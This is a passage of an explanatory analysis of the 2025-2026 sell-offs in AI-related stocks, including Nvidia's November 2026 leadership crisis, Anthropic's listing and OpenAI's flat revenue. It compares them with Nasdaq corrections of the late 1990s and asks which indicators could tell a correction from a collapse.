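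| Late October to 20 November 2025 | Nasdaq −8%, S&P 500 −5% | Doubts about AI spending and about a cut in interest rates | S&P 500 at a new record three weeks after the low |

The DeepSeek fall shows the difference between information and common knowledge. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January, with a paper explaining how it worked. Chip shares plunged only a week later, after the company's app had topped Apple's download chart and investors could see that everyone else was talking about it. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value that day, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

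The tariff fall was the largest of the three and had little to do with AI. It ended when President Trump suspended most of the tariffs on 9 April, and the Nasdaq rose 12% in a day.

The Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell by at least 10% three times in 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Nasdaq-100 tumbles into its third correction this year as AI worries mount* (2026). It had recovered from the first two falls by October. The broader S&P 500 did not drop by 10% during those two falls, and had last done so in March 2025.

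### October to December 2026

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares both peaked on 6 October 2026. Chip shares were among the first to fall sharply. Their main index dropped 7.2% on Friday 30 October and another 3.4% the following Monday, when the Nasdaq-100 entered its third correction of the year. The S&P 500 was then only 4% below its peak, according to Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026).

The worst week ended on 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, its seventh daily loss in a row, and closed more than 10% below its record, according to NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). The Nasdaq composite fell 5.3% that day and 10% over the week. News outlets disagreed on whether this was the index's worst week since April 2025 or since March 2020, because it had also lost almost exactly 10% in the week of the April 2025 tariff announcement. Croucher puts the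 Nasdaq companies' losses for the week at more than $4 trillion. The Nasdaq-100 was briefly more than 20% below its high, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026).

Prices began to recover on Monday 23 November, when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. The company's shares rose 31.5%, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026). Trading stayed erratic, and on Wednesday the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% before closing 0.3% lower, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). Anthropic's shares briefly dropped below the $83 the company had sold them for. By Friday the S&P 500 was up 5.6% for the week, though Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) said it was still heading for its worst November since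 2008.

| Close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq composite |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 6,846 | 23,242 |
| 20 November 2026 | 6,910 | 22,618 |
| 27 November 2026 | 7,298 | 24,130 |
| 1 December 2026 | 7,404 | 24,800 |
| 4 December 2026 | 7,297 | 24,187 |

The recovery stalled on Friday 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that Nvidia fell 7.8% that day and that Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years. The chip index lost 6.4%, according to National Business Daily's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026). By that day's close, the S&P 500 had regained between a third and a half of its losses since October.

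The selling spread more widely on the first of the two bad Fridays, 20 November, when ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors fell. On 4 December investors were leaving AI shares but not the stock market. Only six sectors fell that day, and an hour before the close more of the index's companies were up than down, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

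### Which causes fit

Commentators have mainly blamed four events:

| Proposed cause | Date in 2026 | Mechanism | State of the market by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Federal Reserve rate rise | 16 September | Dearer credit | Three weeks before the S&P 500's record |
| Midterm elections | 3 November | Lower expected profits | Nasdaq-100 already down 10% |
| Huang's resignation from Nvidia | About 12 November | A public shock at the sector's leading company | Ten days into the correction |
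| Anthropic's listing | 19 November | New shares | Chip index already down 27% |

None of the last three can have started the fall, but each may have deepened it.

Changes in interest rates do not explain the daily pattern of losses well. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell on both 20 November and 4 December because investors were buying bonds for safety, so a sudden jump in borrowing costs did not cause either day's losses. Higher rates could still have contributed more gradually, as they may have done in 1999.

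The elections gave investors a reason to expect lower profits. *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress after promising tighter rules for AI and a slower build-out of data centres, and that shares linked to data centres fell as investors expected more oversight. If fewer data centres win approval, Nvidia will sell fewer chips. A fall for this reason would make sense even if no share had been overpriced.

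Huang's resignation is easier to test as a cause because the board reversed it. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week to 20 November and rose 31.5% on the day he came back, so someone who held them through both ended about 1% ahead. But by 20 November the shares were more than 40% below their October peak, so they had already lost at least 22% before that week began. The leadership crisis can account for the worst week, but probably not for most of the earlier decline, which began weeks before he resigned.

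The fall in other chip makers' shares suggests that more was going on. Nvidia fell 14% on 20 November after reports that the American securities regulator was examining its accounts. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Micron and Broadcom fell by more than 10% the same day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). An inquiry into one company's accounts is not obviously bad for its rivals, and AMD could even gain customers from it. Investors may have feared that the whole industry's sales were less solid than they looked, or funds that had borrowed to buy chip shares may have had to sell them all at once. The shares could also have fallen together because the news made investors who doubted the whole sector expect one another to sell.

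Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion from investors, about 2% of the value that Nasdaq companies lost in the same week. A small flow can accompany a large loss, as it did in the spring of 2000. But the supply of Anthropic's own shares doesn't seem to have far exceeded demand. They rose 17% on their first day, and on 4 December they gained more than 4% to a new high while most AI shares fell. Most of the company's shares have yet to reach the market, though, so the lock-up theory will be tested when insiders are free to sell.

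### Why good results did not help

Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion that month, more than double the year-earlier figure, but investors kept selling. They had also sold after strong Nvidia results in 2025. On 20 November, the day after the company reported, its shares opened about 5% higher and closed 3% lower. That sell-off ended within weeks, so a boom is not necessarily over when share prices fail to rise on good news.

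Strong results at a supplier do not rule out a collapse either, because they reflect orders that customers placed months before. In the late 1990s Cisco made much of the equipment that carried internet traffic, as Nvidia now makes many of the chips that run AI. In the quarter to October 2000 Cisco's sales were still about 66% higher than a year earlier, although the Nasdaq had peaked in March. Two quarters later its sales fell 30% from the previous quarter, and it wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold parts.

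On 4 December, Nvidia also confirmed that it would file its quarterly report late. National Business Daily says that the company had found a material weakness in its controls over financial reporting, and that senior managers had failed to disclose relationships as company rules required. Investors can rely less on the revenue figure until the report appears, though this is not evidence that the figure is wrong.

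The other news that day was that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its own target for the quarter. Days before, APA's *US-Börsen (Schluss)* (2026) had reported that OpenAI aimed to triple its revenue in 2027 to more than $100 billion. From a starting rate of $50 billion a year, that would take growth of about 10% every month.

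Investors seem to have taken the OpenAI news seriously in its own right. SoftBank, a Japanese group that invested early in OpenAI, was up 15% in Tokyo before closing down 7%. In New York, companies that rent out computing power fell most. CoreWeave lost 12.2% and Oracle, which has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI, lost 9.5%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*. Both fell further than Nvidia, even though Nvidia also had to explain its late filing.

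OpenAI's figures could mean that demand is collapsing or that it is shifting to other developers. Luke Lango, a technology analyst quoted by Kiplinger, thinks it is probably shifting, because Anthropic's revenue is still growing healthily. If he is right, total spending on computing power need not fall. But OpenAI has made very large commitments to pay for data centres, and it can't use Anthropic's revenue to meet them.

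### Why a correction and a collapse look alike

A fall of 10% happens in most long booms. ABC News' *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving* (2026) called such a drop "not that unusual" the day after the S&P 500 entered its correction. The Nasdaq had five clear ones in the four years before March 2000, measured by closing prices:

| Fall in the Nasdaq composite | Size | Months from the low to a new high |
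|---|---|---|
| June to July 1996 | −17% | 3 |
| January to April 1997 | −13% | 2 |
| October to December 1997 | −14% | 2 |
| July to October 1998 | −30% | 2 |
| July to August 1999 | −13% | 1 |
| March 2000 to October 2002 | −78% | 150 |

Three more falls, in the spring of 1998 and in February and May 1999, only just reached 10%. So by the end of March 2000, when the index was 12% below its peak, investors had seen about eight falls of this size, each followed by a full recovery. Buying after each one had paid off, usually within a few months, so it was reasonable, though wrong, to expect another recovery.

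The size of a fall helps identify a collapse only once the fall is very large. Of the nine falls, two reached 20%, and only one of those became a collapse. The collapse was the only fall to go clearly beyond 30%, which it did on 14 April 2000, five weeks after the peak. An investor who sold then would have lost a third of her money but avoided a further fall of 66%. If she had set her limit at 20%, she would have sold at the end of August 1998 and missed a more than threefold rise. These thresholds are easy to choose in hindsight, and one boom is not enough to test them.

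Rebounds are no more reliable. The American market had its strongest week in more than a year in the week to 27 November 2026 (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). The Nasdaq's best week ever came in the middle of its collapse, when it rose 19% in the week to 2 June 2000. It gained 35% between late May and mid-July that year, then lost almost three-quarters of its value.

International Business Times' *Nasdaq Entered Correction Territory* (2026) reviewed ten earlier Nasdaq corrections and found that the index often fell further in the following month but generally recovered over six months. This fairly describes the usual case, but ten corrections include too few collapses to estimate how likely one is.

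### What would tell them apart

Profit forecasts can help distinguish a correction caused by fear from a lasting fall, since fear alone should leave them mostly unchanged. A cut in forecasts would be strong evidence of a lasting fall. Unchanged forecasts are weak evidence against one, because analysts usually cut their forecasts only after companies warn them, as Cisco's history shows.

Spending plans should change before Nvidia's revenue does, because an order that a hyperscaler cancels today reduces that revenue several months from now. In early December analysts were still raising their forecasts for capital spending, although many fund managers expected a cut. The first announced cut would be ambiguous. A hyperscaler that spends less has more cash left, so its own shares could rise while chip shares fall.

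Credit spreads may be the most useful sign, because lenders care about repayment and gain nothing from a share price that keeps climbing. A spread is the extra yield that a company pays over a government bond. Roughly,

spread = yearly chance of default × share of the loan lost in a default.

If lenders expect to lose 60% of a loan when a borrower defaults, a spread of one percentage point implies a default chance of about 1.7% a year, and a spread of four points implies 6.7%. These figures are upper limits, because part of any spread compensates for the difficulty of reselling the bond. During 2000 the spread on risky American corporate bonds rose from about five points to about nine, while the Nasdaq was still having large rebounds. A similar rise for neoclouds and data-centre ventures would mean that doubt had moved from shareholders to the lenders who finance construction. There were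 signs of strain in late November 2026, when S&P Global Ratings said that Nvidia risked a downgrade.

Who buys during a rebound also matters. In the spring of 2000 professionals sold while individuals kept buying. In the last week of November 2026 some buyers were investors who had sold too much. Andrew Slimmon, a portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley, told Reuters that fast-moving funds had cut their technology holdings so far that they might be "forced to chase back in". Short sellers buying back Nvidia shares after Huang's return added to the demand. Such buying ends once the funds have rebuilt their holdings and the short sellers have closed their positions, so it supports prices less than purchases by people who mean to hold the shares for years. Large American investors must report their end-of-December holdings by mid-February 2027, and those reports will give the first detailed account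 of who sold and who bought.

### The optimists and the pessimists

Optimists attribute the sell-offs to a run of bad luck. The analyst Dan Ives, whom Croucher quotes, called the November fall a "panic driven sell-off" and blamed a "perfect storm" that included the elections, Huang's departure and the Federal Reserve. He thought selling was a mistake because AI's largest effects on the economy were still to come. One of the causes he named has since gone away, which supports his view. Another optimistic argument accepts that companies will spend less. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners said that slower spending would leave hyperscalers with more cash and would "extend the cycle over a longer time period". That would be better for the hyperscalers than for Nvidia.

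Pessimists think investors have changed their minds about something basic. Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, told MarketWatch that investors had assumed for years that all money spent on AI was well spent, and were now questioning it. Hank Smith of Haverford Trust told NPR that AI shares had bounced straight back from earlier falls but that this one was different, and that AI could stay out of favour through 2027. By then the sell-off had lasted longer than those of January and late 2025, but not longer than the tariff fall, which took more than six months from peak to new peak and was followed by another large rise.

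The two sides disagree most about revenue. If OpenAI's growth resumes, or Anthropic and others take the customers it has lost, the fall will look like a correction that bad headlines made worse. If users' spending levels off across the industry, the data centres being built will have too few customers to pay for them, and even December's lower prices will have been too high. OpenAI's two flat months are not enough evidence to tell which will happen. The hyperscalers' next results, due from late January, will show how fast their customers' spending is growing and how much they still plan to build.
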